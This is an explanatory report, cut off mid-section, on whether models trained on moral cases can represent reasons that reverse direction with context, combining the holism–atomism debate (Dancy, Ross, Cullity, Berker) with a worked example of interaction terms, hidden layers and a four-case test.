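# Can models trained on moral cases represent reasons that change direction with context?

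## Reasons that change direction: the philosophical claim

Someone who borrows a book has a reason to return it to the lender. Suppose the borrower then learns that the lender stole the book. Returning it to the lender now seems wrong, and having borrowed it no longer seems to be a reason to do so. Some moral philosophers conclude from examples like this that the same fact can count for an act in one situation and against it in another. Others think the fact counts the same way in both situations, but a stronger opposing reason outweighs it in the second.

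The question of whether a reason can change direction with context began as a dispute about the structure of morality. It now applies to machines too, because researchers train computer models on moral cases that people have judged. Can a model trained this way represent such a reason, and how could anyone tell? Several different things can look like a change of direction, so the philosophical claim needs to be stated carefully before it is applied to models.

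### Reasons, valence and weight

A consideration is any fact about a situation that may bear on what someone ought to do, such as the fact that she made a promise or that a remark would hurt someone. It is a reason when it counts for or against a particular act in that situation. A reason need not be decisive. For example, good reviews are a reason to see a film even on an evening when one has to work. A reason's valence (also called "polarity" or "valency") is the direction it counts in, and its weight is how strongly it counts. The verdict, which is whether the act is right or wrong overall, depends on all the reasons together.

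Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher most closely associated with the idea that valence can vary, calls his view holism about reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defines it as the doctrine that a fact which gives someone a reason in one situation may give none in another, or may even count the opposite way. On the opposing view, atomism, a feature that is a reason in one case must remain a reason, with the same polarity, in any other. Donnan (2008) reproduces this definition from Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* (2004). Holism is a claim about what is possible, so *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, describes it as consistent with some considerations counting the same way in every actual case.

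Dancy's clearest example is about perception, not morality. If something looks red to a person, that is normally some reason for her to believe it is red. But if she also believes she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy insists that the appearance is then no reason at all to believe the thing is red, not even a defeated one. In his parallel example about action, the fact that something is against the law is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life.

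In ethics, the standard example is pleasure. If a person would enjoy something, such as a picnic, that normally counts in favour of doing it. Garrett Cullity, in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), reports the holists' leading example, in which enjoyment of cruelty or humiliation counts against an act rather than merely failing to support it.

Dancy places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks moral reasons behave differently from other reasons, such as reasons for beliefs about colour. Nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones, he argues, so it would be strange if those reasons obeyed a logic of their own. This argument has some force, but his examples support it less than they seem to. As Väyrynen (2018) notes in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, everyone can agree that derivative reasons, which get their force from some more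 basic reason or end, vary with context. The fact that something looks red is plausibly a derivative reason, since it supports a belief only by being evidence of the thing's colour. The fact that an act breaks the law also seems to be a derivative reason when breaking the law is a means of protest. Atomists deny only that basic reasons can vary as well.

### Four things a context can do

New circumstances can outweigh a reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of a lie that saves a life. The lying still counts against the act as much as before, but saving a life counts for more. An outweighed reason may still have effects, such as regret or a duty to compensate the person deceived.

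Circumstances can also change a reason's weight without changing its direction. If a remark would be funny, that is a reason to make it, and the reason is stronger when the mood in the room is too sombre. The sombre mood is an amplifier, a circumstance that strengthens a reason. An attenuator weakens one. For example, if a guest has promised to come to lunch and his friend mentions that she hardly minds whether he does, his promise still gives him a reason to go, but a weaker one.

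A disabler stops a consideration from being a reason at all. On a common view, a promise extracted by threats gives no reason to keep it, not even one that other reasons outweigh. Dancy pairs disablers with enablers, which are conditions that must hold for a consideration to be a reason. The absence of threats enables an ordinary promise to give a reason to keep it, but is not itself another reason to do so.

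The fourth possibility is reversal. The consideration is still a reason, but it counts in the other direction, as pleasure does when someone takes pleasure in cruelty.

Any of the four can flip the verdict on an act, so a flipped verdict is poor evidence of a reversal. A reversal can also leave the verdict unchanged, as with the beating, which is wrong whether or not the attacker enjoys it.

The stolen book shows how easily the two are confused. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, lists the return of a borrowed item among Dancy's examples of features whose expected significance the context reverses, because it is wrong to return the item to a thief. But that is a verdict, and at least three accounts of the reasons would produce it. The loan might still favour returning the book to the lender but be outweighed by the owner's claim, it might no longer count as a reason, or it might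 now count against returning the book. The third account is the least plausible, because what counts against giving the book to the thief is that it belongs to somebody else, which would be just as true if the borrower had found it on a bench. The example is therefore better evidence for disabling than for reversal.

According to Väyrynen, one standard atomist objection to holism in general is that the holists' examples show only that some invariant reason has lost to a stronger one. He concludes that examples alone cannot settle the matter, since the two sides describe the same examples differently, and people's judgements about which description fits may be unreliable. A review of *Ethics without Principles* in the *Times Literary Supplement* illustrates the difficulty with the punishment of a murderer. One can hold that the pain is still bad but the value of punishment outweighs it, or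 that the murder has made the pain good rather than bad. The reviewer suspects that each side could restate the other's account in its own terms, which would leave them arguing over which account was more natural.

That suspicion may be too pessimistic, because the descriptions imply the same verdict about the murderer but can imply different verdicts about other cases. If the pain still counts against punishing him, a punishment that did the same good with less pain would be better. If the pain counts in favour, the less painful punishment need not be better. Still, a single verdict isn't enough to show which description is right.

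### Features that always count the same way

The classic atomist is W. D. Ross, who in 1930 proposed a list of basic duties, such as keeping promises, being just, showing gratitude and not causing harm. He called them prima facie duties, a label he later admitted was unfortunate because it suggests duties that exist only at first glance. He meant that each of these features always makes its own contribution to whether an act is right. Later philosophers use the term "pro tanto", meaning "as far as that goes". Justice always counts in an act's favour, though a just act may still be wrong. Dancy's example is a case where an unjust act would save Holland from flooding. On Ross's view, each basic feature always counts in the same direction, but the verdict changes with circumstances and no formula gives the balance of reasons in advance.

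Ross thought that a person first recognises that a feature counts in favour in one case, and then sees at once that it must count in favour everywhere. Dancy questions how anything seen in one case could guarantee anything about all the others. The usual answer is an isolation test, on which a feature is relevant here if it would decide the issue in any case where it was the only relevant feature. Dancy replies that every feature passes this test, because if only one feature is relevant, it must decide the issue. Without the word "relevant", the test would require us to imagine an act that is kind and has no other features, which makes no sense. He compares it to measuring what one footballer contributed to a win by imagining the match with nobody else on the pitch. He also gives a counterexample to the rule about promises. If someone promises not to keep her next three promises, it is far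 from obvious what the fact that she promised then counts for.

Atomists can concede some variation and keep the core of their view. One way is to let ordinary considerations vary while holding the virtues fixed. A lie in a game of bluff is not dishonest, so lying may vary in what it contributes, while dishonesty always counts against an act. Dancy doubts this, since it would be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, yet that seems to be no reason to do it. Another way is to describe the reason more fully. On this proposal, the full reason for keeping a promise is that one made an informed and uncoerced promise to do something permissible, and that always counts in favour of keeping it. Dancy objects that the longer description guarantees that it contains a reason but is not itself a reason, since the absence of coercion does not favour anything.

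This last exchange is partly about terminology, but it matters for the rest of the report because whether a consideration varies in valence depends on how finely one describes it. For example, "the agent would enjoy it" can count for or against an act depending on context, while "the agent would enjoy making someone suffer" may always count in the same direction.

Cullity uses this observation to defend a middle position, that some considerations vary in valence and others never do. He argues that inflicting suffering on others for one's own enjoyment always counts against an act, even when the victim is a megalomaniac whom someone must harm to save the world. There may then be good reason to make the man suffer, but none to do it for fun. One can construct other considerations that never vary in the same way, by taking one that does vary, finding a class of cases in which it counts against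 an act, and including that class in the description.

Cullity rejects the atomists' view that the longer descriptions, if available, are the real reasons. He argues that a reason must be something that could move a rational person to act, and that being moved by a reason is, at some level, explaining one's own action to oneself. What belongs in an explanation depends on what is normal in the circumstances. Someone who goes to the pub because she would enjoy it does not explain her trip by the absence of malice in her enjoyment, so that absence is not part of her reason, though it could still be true that malice would have removed the reason.

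Cullity also argues that a consideration loses its usual force when its content goes against something a good person would care about. Enjoyment, curiosity, promises and laws can all have good or bad contents. For example, one can enjoy a walk or a humiliation, and promise to help a friend or a swindler. In most of his examples, the consideration only loses its force. A promise to do something evil gives no reason to keep it, but he does not claim that it gives a reason to break it. Enjoyment is the exception, which he explicitly describes as counting against an act when its content is bad. So even among philosophers who accept variable valence, disabling is easier to find than reversal, and tests for reversal have fewer uncontroversial cases to draw on than the literature's long lists suggest.

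Roger Crisp's *Ethics without reasons?* distinguishes weak holism, which allows for some invariant reasons, from strong holism, which does not. Crisp's own candidate for an invariant reason is that an act causes suffering to a non-rational being, which he says always counts against the act. Neither his example nor Cullity's proves that the valence could never change. But it is hard to construct a convincing case in which it does, and strong holism would require such a case for every consideration.

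### Default reasons

If context can make anything a reason, as holism allows, then the colour of someone's shoelaces has in principle the same status as pain. According to McKeever and Ridge in *Turning on Default Reasons*, particularists themselves have noticed the danger that this view flattens the normative landscape, when there is surely an important difference between shoelaces and promises.

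Holists usually respond with the idea of a default reason, a consideration that counts in a certain direction unless something in the context cancels or reverses it. Pain is bad by default, so only the cases where it is not bad need further explanation. Shoelace colour counts only when something special makes it matter, such as a gang that attacks people in red laces. Cullity's "presumptive reasons" are similar. They are genuine reasons unless something undermines them, and a good person treats them as such. Philosophers still disagree about whether a default is a fact about morality or only a convenient starting assumption for someone with limited information.

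### Why holism does not entail particularism

Dancy uses holism to support moral particularism. In his 2004 formulation, particularism is the view that the possibility of moral thought and judgement does not depend on a suitable supply of moral principles. Generalism is the view that it does. The principles can be overall principles, which give a verdict (breaking a promise is always wrong), or contributory standards, which give only a direction (breaking a promise always counts against an act).

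Holism does not entail particularism, because principles can include exceptions, as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in 2005. If promises sometimes count for nothing, then no standard of the form "promises always count in favour" is true, and the same goes for every other consideration. But a principle can state the conditions under which a consideration counts. Väyrynen gives a simple example: that one promised to do something is a reason to do it, unless the promise was given under deception or duress. Here the promise is the reason and duress is a disabler. A principle can also include a reversal. "That one would enjoy an act counts for it, unless the enjoyment is in another's suffering, in which case it counts against" is both general and holist. McKeever and Ridge add that Kant arguably held a similar view about happiness, on which it counts in favour of an act when the moral law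 permits its pursuit and otherwise counts for nothing.

Particularists answer first that the list of exceptions has no obvious end. Once duress is added, someone will point to a promise to do something immoral, and once that is added, another exception turns up. Second, they argue that even if a finite list existed, holism would make it a "cosmic accident", in Dancy's phrase, that reasons fit it. Generalists reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were the same thing as being a pleasure free of malice, pleasure would vary in valence, but the principle about it would not be an accident.

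A hedged principle is meant to avoid an endless list of exceptions by using a clause such as "other things being equal". The challenge is to give that clause a definite meaning. Väyrynen develops such an account and argues that the best explanation of particular moral facts relies on principles even if holism is true. Richard Holton, in his symposium with Cullity, is closer to the particularists. He accepts that every true moral verdict may follow from some finite set of true principles, but denies that any single finite set yields all of the verdicts.

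The two questions are logically independent, and philosophers combine their answers in different ways. Cullity points out that Crisp and Joseph Raz reject both exceptionless principles linking descriptions to verdicts and variable valence, while Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith accept that valence might vary and still defend principles. Selim Berker raises a different worry, that particularists who deny any finite formula for combining reasons are left without a clear notion of what a reason is.

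This claim has fairly modest implications for a study of machines. A model that handled reversals correctly would not show that particularism is true, because it might have learned a principle with an "unless" clause. Nor would a model's failure refute holism, which is a view about reasons, since a model can be bad at handling reasons of any kind.

### What it means to train a model on cases

Here, a model is a computer program that takes a description of a case and outputs a judgement, such as "acceptable" or "wrong", or a number on a scale between the two. The description can be ordinary text or a list of features that the designers choose in advance. Each case then gets a value for every feature, such as 1 if a promise was made, 0 if no threat was used, and 5 if five people were helped. If the designers leave threats off the list, the model can't distinguish a free promise from a forced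 one.

The model learns how to get from a description to a judgement from labelled cases, without anyone writing down the rule. Its designers collect a training set of cases, each labelled with the judgement that people gave. The model's internal numbers, called parameters, typically start at random values. For each case, the program works out a judgement, measures how far it is from the label, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this many times over the whole training set. Because a model can do well on those cases by memorising them, the designers check its judgements on a test set of other labelled cases that they kept out of training.

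A neural network is a model built from layers of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the output to the next layer. Engineers often call the parameters "weights", which can be confused with the weight of a reason. A parameter deep inside a network need not correspond to any reason that a person could name. Large language models, which run today's chatbots, are very large neural networks first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Dancy has appealed to neural networks to defend his account of how people learn morality.

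The labels are usually verdicts on whole acts. A training case might record that people judged it wrong to return the stolen book to the lender, but not whether they thought the loan was a reason to return it that was outweighed, no reason at all, or a reason against returning it.

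## A worked example: what a model must compute and a test must vary

A small example with invented numbers shows what a model must compute to represent a reversal, and which cases a researcher must test to find one. It uses two features, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. F is whether the agent enjoys the act, and C is whether the act hurts someone. Each combination of F and C has an acceptability score, which is higher for more acceptable acts.

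| | Agent does not enjoy it (F = 0) | Agent enjoys it (F = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hurts nobody (C = 0) | 5 | 7 |
| Hurts someone (C = 1) | 3 | 1 |

Enjoyment adds 2 to the score of a harmless act, such as a picnic, and subtracts 2 from the score of a harmful one, such as a beating. The same pattern appears in the theory of value. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. Brown illustrates it with values of 4 for an unhappy virtuous person, 6 for a happy virtuous person, 2 for an unhappy vicious person and 0 for a happy vicious person. Each value is 1 less than the corresponding score in the table.

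### What an additive model gets wrong

The simplest model gives each feature a fixed effect and adds the effects, so the score is a + bF + cC. Fitting it usually means choosing a, b and c to minimize the sum of squared errors. If all four cases are equally common, b is the average score of the enjoyed acts minus the average score of the others. The enjoyed acts average (7 + 1)/2 = 4, and the others average (5 + 3)/2 = 4, so b is zero. Harmless acts average 6 and harmful ones 2, so c is −4.

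The best additive model is therefore 6 − 4C. It predicts 6 for a case with neither feature (true score 5), 6 for enjoyment only (true score 7), 2 for harm only (true score 3) and 2 for both (true score 1). Someone who took b as a measure of moral importance would conclude that enjoyment is irrelevant. But enjoyment raises the true score by 2 when there is no harm and lowers it by 2 when there is, and b is zero because these effects cancel.

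They cancel only because the mix of cases is even. If nine in ten training cases are harmless, and half the acts in each group are enjoyable to the agent, then b is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6, and the model rates a beating as more acceptable when the attacker enjoys it. Its predictions are off by 0.2 for harmless acts and by 1.8 for harmful ones. Because harmful acts are rare, the average error is 0.36, compared with 1 for the model fitted to the even mix. A good average score on a test set with the same mix would be no evidence that the model had captured the reversal.

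An exact fit needs a term for the combination of features:

score = 5 + 2F − 2C − 4FC

The product FC is 1 only when the agent enjoys an act that hurts someone. Statisticians call this term an interaction because it makes the effect of one feature depend on the value of the other. Here the effect of enjoyment is 2 − 4C, which is +2 for harmless acts and −2 for harmful ones. Other coefficients on FC would produce the other ways context can change a reason.

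| Coefficient on FC | Effect of enjoyment, harmless act | Effect of enjoyment, harmful act | What the harm does to enjoyment as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | +2 | nothing, though it may outweigh it |
| −1 | +2 | +1 | attenuates it |
| −2 | +2 | 0 | disables it |
| −4 | +2 | −2 | reverses it |

So a reversal requires an interaction, but not every interaction is a reversal. Reading the coefficients one at a time can also mislead. If a researcher codes "no" as −1 instead of 0, the formula for the same four scores becomes 4 − 2C − FC, which has no separate term for enjoyment. The differences between cases are still +2 and −2, so a researcher should look at those.

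### Exclusive-or and the hidden layer

The four true scores differ from the additive model's predictions by −1, +1, +1 and −1. The difference is positive when exactly one feature is present and negative otherwise. This is the pattern of exclusive-or, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Exclusive-or is a standard example of a function that a neural network cannot compute without a hidden layer (a layer of units between the inputs and the output). Without one, the output unit works directly on F and C. Computing exclusive-or would require that switching F on raise the unit's total when C is 0 and lower it when C is 1, but the parameter on F is the same in both cases. Then passing the total through a cut-off or a rising curve does not help, because neither can turn a rise into a fall.

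One hidden layer solves the problem. One hidden unit can compute F + C − 1 and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 in the other three cases, so it computes FC. If two more hidden units copy F and C, the output unit can compute the exact formula from these three outputs.

A different network can compute the same scores with two hidden units. The first outputs F − C when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is active only for harmless enjoyment. The second applies the same rule to F + 2C − 1, which gives 0 for harmless acts, 1 for harm without enjoyment and 2 for harm with enjoyment. Adding twice the first output to 5 and subtracting twice the second gives 5, 7, 3 and 1. The two networks agree on every case, but neither hidden unit in the second network represents enjoyment as such.

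With more yes/no features, one hidden layer is still enough in principle, because it can include a unit for every possible combination. Small networks such as the one the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained on moral cases are therefore not too simple in principle to represent a reversal. But twenty features have more than a million combinations, so this doesn't show that a network will learn a reversal from a realistic number of cases.

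### Four cases, not two

Write f(F, C) for the score a model gives. The effect of enjoyment in context c is

f(F = 1, c) − f(F = 0, c)

and the test for a reversal is whether this difference is positive in one context and negative in another. In the example it is 7 − 5 = 2 for harmless acts and 1 − 3 = −2 for harmful ones. Each difference comes from a minimal pair, two descriptions that differ only in whether the agent enjoys the act. The test needs one pair in each context, which makes four cases.

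The test needs all four cases. If a researcher only describes an enjoyable act and then adds that it hurts someone, the score drops from 7 to 1, but it would drop just as far if enjoyment always added 2 and hurting someone always subtracted 6. A third case would still leave the effect of enjoyment unknown in one of the two contexts. This matters for experiments such as Contextual MoralChoice, which changes the circumstances of dilemmas put to 22 language models. Such changes can show that context matters, but to show that a consideration has changed direction, a researcher must also add and remove that consideration within each context.

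In practice the scores will be noisy, because a model may answer differently when the wording changes slightly. A researcher would therefore need several versions of each description, and both differences would have to be reliably different from zero. A statistically significant interaction would not be enough, since effects of +2 and +1, which have the same direction, would also produce one.

### What yes/no labels hide

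Suppose people call an act acceptable if its score is at least 4. The table compares the example with a purely additive model, 5 + 2F − 4C, in which enjoyment always counts in favour of the act.

| | Neither | Enjoyment only | Harm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with reversal | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Score with 5 + 2F − 4C | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdict, for both sets of scores | acceptable | acceptable | wrong | wrong |

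The verdicts are the same in both rows and depend only on C. A model could get every label right by learning the rule "wrong if it hurts someone", without representing anything about enjoyment. In the additive row, hurting someone flips the verdict on an enjoyable act even though no reason changes direction.

Yes/no labels show a reversal only if a feature changes the label in both contexts, in opposite directions. No single pass mark produces that pattern for these scores. With a pass mark of 2, enjoyment changes only the harmful act's label, from acceptable to unacceptable. With a pass mark of 6, it changes only the harmless act's label, from unacceptable to acceptable.

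Slightly richer labels would be enough to preserve the reversal. If people could call acts "wrong", "permissible" or "good", with boundaries at 2 and 6, enjoyment would move a harmless act from permissible to good and a harmful one from permissible to wrong. The proportion of people who approve can also preserve the reversal. If people's pass marks are spread evenly between 0 and 8, the four acts get approval from 62.5%, 87.5%, 37.5% and 12.5% of them. A dataset that records only the majority verdict loses this information.

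The test looks for a change of sign because the sign of an effect depends less on the scale of measurement than its size does. Suppose a feature raises a model's probability of answering "acceptable" from 50% to 73% in one context and from 95% to 98% in another. In percentage points, the effect is much larger in the first context. But many models calculate in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of that answer, before converting to a probability. On that scale both increases are about 1, so whether the feature has a weaker effect in the second context depends on the scale used.

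A sign change does not have this problem. If 7 is above 5 and 1 is below 3, any rescaling that preserves strict order keeps the first difference positive and the second negative. The rescaling can differ between contexts, because the test compares scores only within a context. Brown makes a related point about separability, the condition that parts rank the same way whatever they are combined with. A set of values that meets this condition still meets it after any order-preserving change of scale. A pass mark cannot create a reversal, but it can hide one by giving different scores the same verdict.

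### Renaming the features

The reversal disappears if one describes the cases differently. Let H be harmless enjoyment and K be cruel enjoyment, meaning enjoyment of an act that hurts someone. The same four scores are now

score = 5 + 2H − 2C − 2K

and every feature has a constant effect. The network with two hidden units was already using this formula, since its first unit computes H and its second computes C + K.

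Graham Oddie, whose version of the Kantian example Brown discusses, redescribed it using only two features. He keeps virtue and replaces happiness with whether the person gets what she deserves. The equivalent here is a feature J, which is 1 if the agent's feelings suit the act (she enjoys a harmless act or does not enjoy a harmful one). The scores are then 5 − 4C + 2J, where J is the exclusive-or of F and C.

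Brown's method works for every pattern, unlike Oddie's. It gives values to very unspecific propositions, such as "it is not the case that the agent enjoys the act and the act hurts someone", which is worth 13/3 in this example. Three such denials are true of each case, and their values add up to its score. Brown admits that these propositions are poor candidates for what fundamentally has value. But he concludes that additivity does not matter for propositions, because additivity, properly defined, puts no limit on the values of complete cases.

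If adding new features can make any table of scores additive, holism might be a fact about the vocabulary we use to describe cases rather than about reasons. We can't rule this out from the scores alone, but holists and atomists both have reasons to think some lists of features are better than others.

A redescription can be an improvement. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likes cycling and likes listening to music, but dislikes doing both at once, because he cares about focus and can't focus on either when he combines them. Adding focus to the list of features supplies something that was missing. *Atomism About Value* (2004) defends the general view that all moral value comes ultimately from simple features whose contribution never changes.

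Holists can object that H and K are not simple, and that their constancy comes from their definitions. Cruel enjoyment cannot occur unless someone is hurt, so nobody can check whether it would count the same way in a harmless act. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, calls counterexamples to holism "cheap" when they build a full description of the context into the feature. He notes that holists may need to restrict their claim to features that one can state in a finite or helpful form. But that restriction would not exclude "cruel enjoyment", which is a short and familiar description. An atomist can also reply that simplicity depends on which features one starts with, since someone who began with H and K would define enjoyment as "H or K".

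Holists have a better reply, based on what people act for. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, distinguishes the ground of a reason, which we value and act for the sake of, from its modifiers, the amplifiers and attenuators. In his example, a man can save either his wife or two strangers. If the marriage were a separate ground, the man would be acting both to save his wife and to save his marriage, which Tucker finds a comically awkward description of his motives. It is more natural to say that he acts for his wife's sake and that the marriage makes her wellbeing count for more.

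Tucker's distinction supports the holist about the picnic, since the absence of malice is no more part of why people go than it was in Cullity's example of the pub. Its support for her is less clear in the case of the beating, because the attacker's pleasure in someone's pain does seem to be what people object to. The distinction gives a principled way to choose between vocabularies, but applying it requires evidence about motives and attitudes that a table of scores does not contain.

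### Whether scores can reveal a valence

An enjoyable beating scores 1, which is 4 below the baseline of 5. Even with F and C fixed as the features, at least three explanations are consistent with that score.

| Account | Enjoyment | Harm | Cruelty as a further reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment counts against the act | −2 | −2 | none | −4 |
| Enjoyment makes the harm count for more | +2 | −6 | none | −4 |
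| The combination counts against the act | +2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

Only the first account contains a reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* raises the choice between the first two as a question for holists. When someone enjoys another person's pain, why is the pleasure bad, rather than the pain worse? The third account resembles G. E. Moore's view that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. According to *Two kinds of holism about values*, an earlier paper by Brown, Moore keeps the values of the parts constant but denies that they add up to the value of the whole, while Dancy lets them vary. Brown prefers Moore's view, partly because it avoids positing more values than necessary.

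Berker's argument against particularism shows how serious this problem could become. Particularists assume that ordinary facts about an act give rise to reasons, and that these reasons determine whether the act is right or wrong. They are holists about the first step and deny that any finite formula describes the second. Berker argues that combining these views leaves them without a coherent notion of a reason.

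He compares reasons to forces in physics. In a simplified Newtonian world, the gravitational pull of one particle on another does not depend on which other particles are present, and the total force is the sum of the separate pulls. If each pull instead depended on all the other particles, and the pulls combined in a way no formula captures, it would be hard to explain what it means for one particle to pull another to the left. It would not mean that the second particle would move left if nothing else acted on it, that removing the pull would make it move further right, or that the pull contributes a leftward component to the total force.

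One definition of a reason that Berker considers, the "removal" conception, is close to the four-case test. On this definition, a feature is a reason for an act if removing it would make the act less right. Holists cannot accept this, because removing one feature may change what the others count for. Dancy gives the example of doing a favour for a friend. He suggests that the friendship is a reason to do it, yet doing the same for someone who is not a friend might be even better.

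On another definition, a reason for an act is something that contributes to making it right. This works if reasons combine by addition, but Berker shows that it fails for many other ways of combining them. Suppose the total is the square of one reason's value plus the value of another. If the first is a reason against the act with a value of −3, it adds 9 to the case for the act, so calling it a reason against tells us nothing about its contribution. Berker therefore requires the combination to be "quasi-additive", meaning that reasons for an act must always improve the overall case for it and reasons against must always worsen it.

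Suppose enjoyment is always worth +2 and harm always −2, and a rule combines them by adding the two values and their product. Together they give 2 − 2 − 4 = −4, so the rule produces all four scores in the worked example without any change of valence. But the rule is not quasi-additive, because making enjoyment a stronger reason, worth +3, would lower the total for the beating to 3 − 2 − 6 = −5. Without the requirement of quasi-additivity, one could call enjoyment a reason in favour of the beating even though strengthening it lowers the total.

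Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that particularists do not need to know in advance that reasons combine quasi-additively. Their view doesn't rule this out, and they could have inductive grounds for believing it if reasons have combined that way in every situation considered so far. She also distinguishes a reason's direct contribution from its indirect effect on other reasons. Suppose someone deciding whether to go to a bar knows that the band is bad, then learns that it plays folk music, which they dislike. The folk music counts against going, but if bad playing is easier to bear in folk music, the overall case for going may improve.

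Lechler's reply may work for a particularist who can judge directly what each reason contributes. It is less useful to a researcher who sees only a model's scores, because the four-case test measures the direct and indirect effects together. Berker's worry about the lack of a formula does not apply to trained models, since any trained model combines its inputs by some finite calculation. But a researcher who knows the formula must still decide which parts of it to call reasons. A sign change shows that the net effect of enjoyment has reversed. To conclude that enjoyment itself now counts against the act, the researcher must also assume that enjoyment does not work by changing the weight of the harm.

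Varying the severity of the harm would help test that assumption. If enjoyment triples the weight of whatever harm the act does, its net effect should become less negative as the harm gets smaller, and eventually turn positive. For a harm a quarter as bad, enjoyment would add 2 and the extra weight on the harm would subtract only 1. If enjoyment instead counts by a fixed amount against any act that hurts someone, its effect should stay at −2. A holist could let that amount depend on severity too, so the result would not be conclusive, but it would distinguish two accounts that fit the original four scores equally well.

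## Can such reasons be learned from cases at all?

The worked example started from a known pattern and showed which cases would reveal it. A learner starts instead with some judged cases and does not yet know the pattern. Some philosophers argue that if moral reasons depended on context as much as particularists claim, nobody could learn to judge a new case. Their argument is about people, but it applies equally to a trained model, which also has to judge new cases after learning from a limited set of examples.

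### The argument from patterns

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made the best-known version of this argument in 2000, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. People learn words like "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and can then apply them to new acts. As Tsu (2020) reconstructs the next step in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, the possible instances of a moral word are unlimited but human minds are limited, so the instances must share a pattern that people can grasp. This pattern must be describable in non-moral terms, and a statement that connects it with a verdict is a moral principle. So if people can learn moral words, there are moral principles.

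The three philosophers use a broken promise to illustrate how descriptions lead to verdicts. Someone learns that an act breaks a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges the act right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again. Both changes can be fully explained by some reasons outweighing others.

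The argument does not rule out reversals, since a principle with an "unless" clause is also a pattern that someone could learn. It is aimed at a stronger claim called shapelessness, which Tsu takes from the philosopher John McDowell. This is the claim that there may be no way to group just the things a moral term applies to in non-moral terms, however many of them one lists. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication* defends this claim against Jackson, Pettit and Smith, and concludes that particularism remains viable.

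Learning from cases requires some pattern in the verdicts. Suppose 20 yes/no features describe every case, which allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 distinct cases. If the verdicts had no pattern, so that every way of assigning "right" and "wrong" to those cases was equally likely, knowing the verdicts on 1,000 of them would leave every other case at fifty-fifty, and no learning method could do better than guessing. But a pattern that allows better guesses may have exceptions and be far too complicated for anyone to state, so it is unclear whether it should be called a principle.

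### Moral knowledge as a skill

*Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (Dancy 1999) answers the charge that an extreme particularist cannot explain how people acquire moral concepts. The charge assumes that people learn these concepts from instances, and that the instances must resemble each other in a way that only a generalist can accept. Dancy argues that this reasoning is unsound. According to Guarini, Dancy also suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. A network still follows rules, such as the procedure for adjusting its parameters, but none of them is about promises or killing.

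The philosopher Paul Churchland makes the positive case in *Rules*. He points out how hard it is to write down rules that would make someone a skilled athlete, pianist or chess master. He also argues that no biological creature could search a vast stock of rules for the relevant ones and apply them in time to act. He looks to computational neuroscience for a better account of how people store and use moral knowledge.

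On the account Tsu attributes to him, the brain's network responds in similar ways to cases that fall under the same moral concept, even if no feature is common to all of them. People judge a new case by how closely it resembles a prototype, a cluster of central features that typical examples more or less share. An act can count as cruel because it is similar enough to typical cruelty, without meeting any definition.

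The comparison with skill shows that people can judge without consulting rules, but their judgements may still follow a pattern. Children, for example, speak grammatically long before they can state a rule of grammar, yet linguists can describe the rules their speech follows.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith anticipated the appeal to prototypes. They reply that if something falls under a concept by having enough of the central features, then the concept's instances do share a pattern, though the pattern is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Tsu objects that such a list cannot explain why one instance is more typical than another when both satisfy it. This is a good objection to a bare list, but a weighted score would avoid it. If each central feature adds to the score and a concept applies above a certain total, then more typical instances are those with higher totals, and the pattern is still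 finite.

Prototypes also help holists less than they might hope. If a learner has one prototype of an acceptable act and one of a wrong act, and assigns each case to the prototype it matches on more features, then each feature always moves a case towards the same prototype, so no reversal is possible. This is the additive model from the worked example, with a cut-off. To represent enjoyment as good at a picnic and bad at a beating, the learner needs several prototypes for at least one of the two verdicts, or a measure of resemblance that considers combinations of features.

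The philosopher Andy Clark accepts Churchland's view that the cases a moral concept covers need not share any non-moral feature, but he defends a role for rules that summarize past judgements. He thinks people need such rules as a starting point for resolving disagreements, for instance when Muslim parents and a head teacher differ over whether a girl should take part in events that bring her physically close to boys. Tsu replies that the parents could offer a parable instead of a rule. Even if Clark is right that people need these rules to resolve disagreements, they may have made the original judgements without them.

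Guarini calls a claim surveyable if it is short enough to use as a premise in practical reasoning. He raises the possibility that features have strong tendencies to count in particular directions, that nobody could learn to judge cases without such tendencies, and that no surveyable list could state all the exceptions. He suggests that the truth would then lie somewhere between generalism and particularism. A learner could have a pattern in the sense Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument requires, but no principle that could guide anyone's thinking. This is compatible with Dancy's particularism, which is a claim about what moral thought depends on.

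### Guarini's three grades of holism

Guarini agrees that networks are relevant to the dispute, but he thinks they count against the stronger forms of holism. Dancy distinguishes extreme holism, on which nothing is a reason except in a context, from moderate holism, which allows default reasons. He accepts the moderate form. Guarini divides the extreme form in two and calls the stronger version ultra holism.

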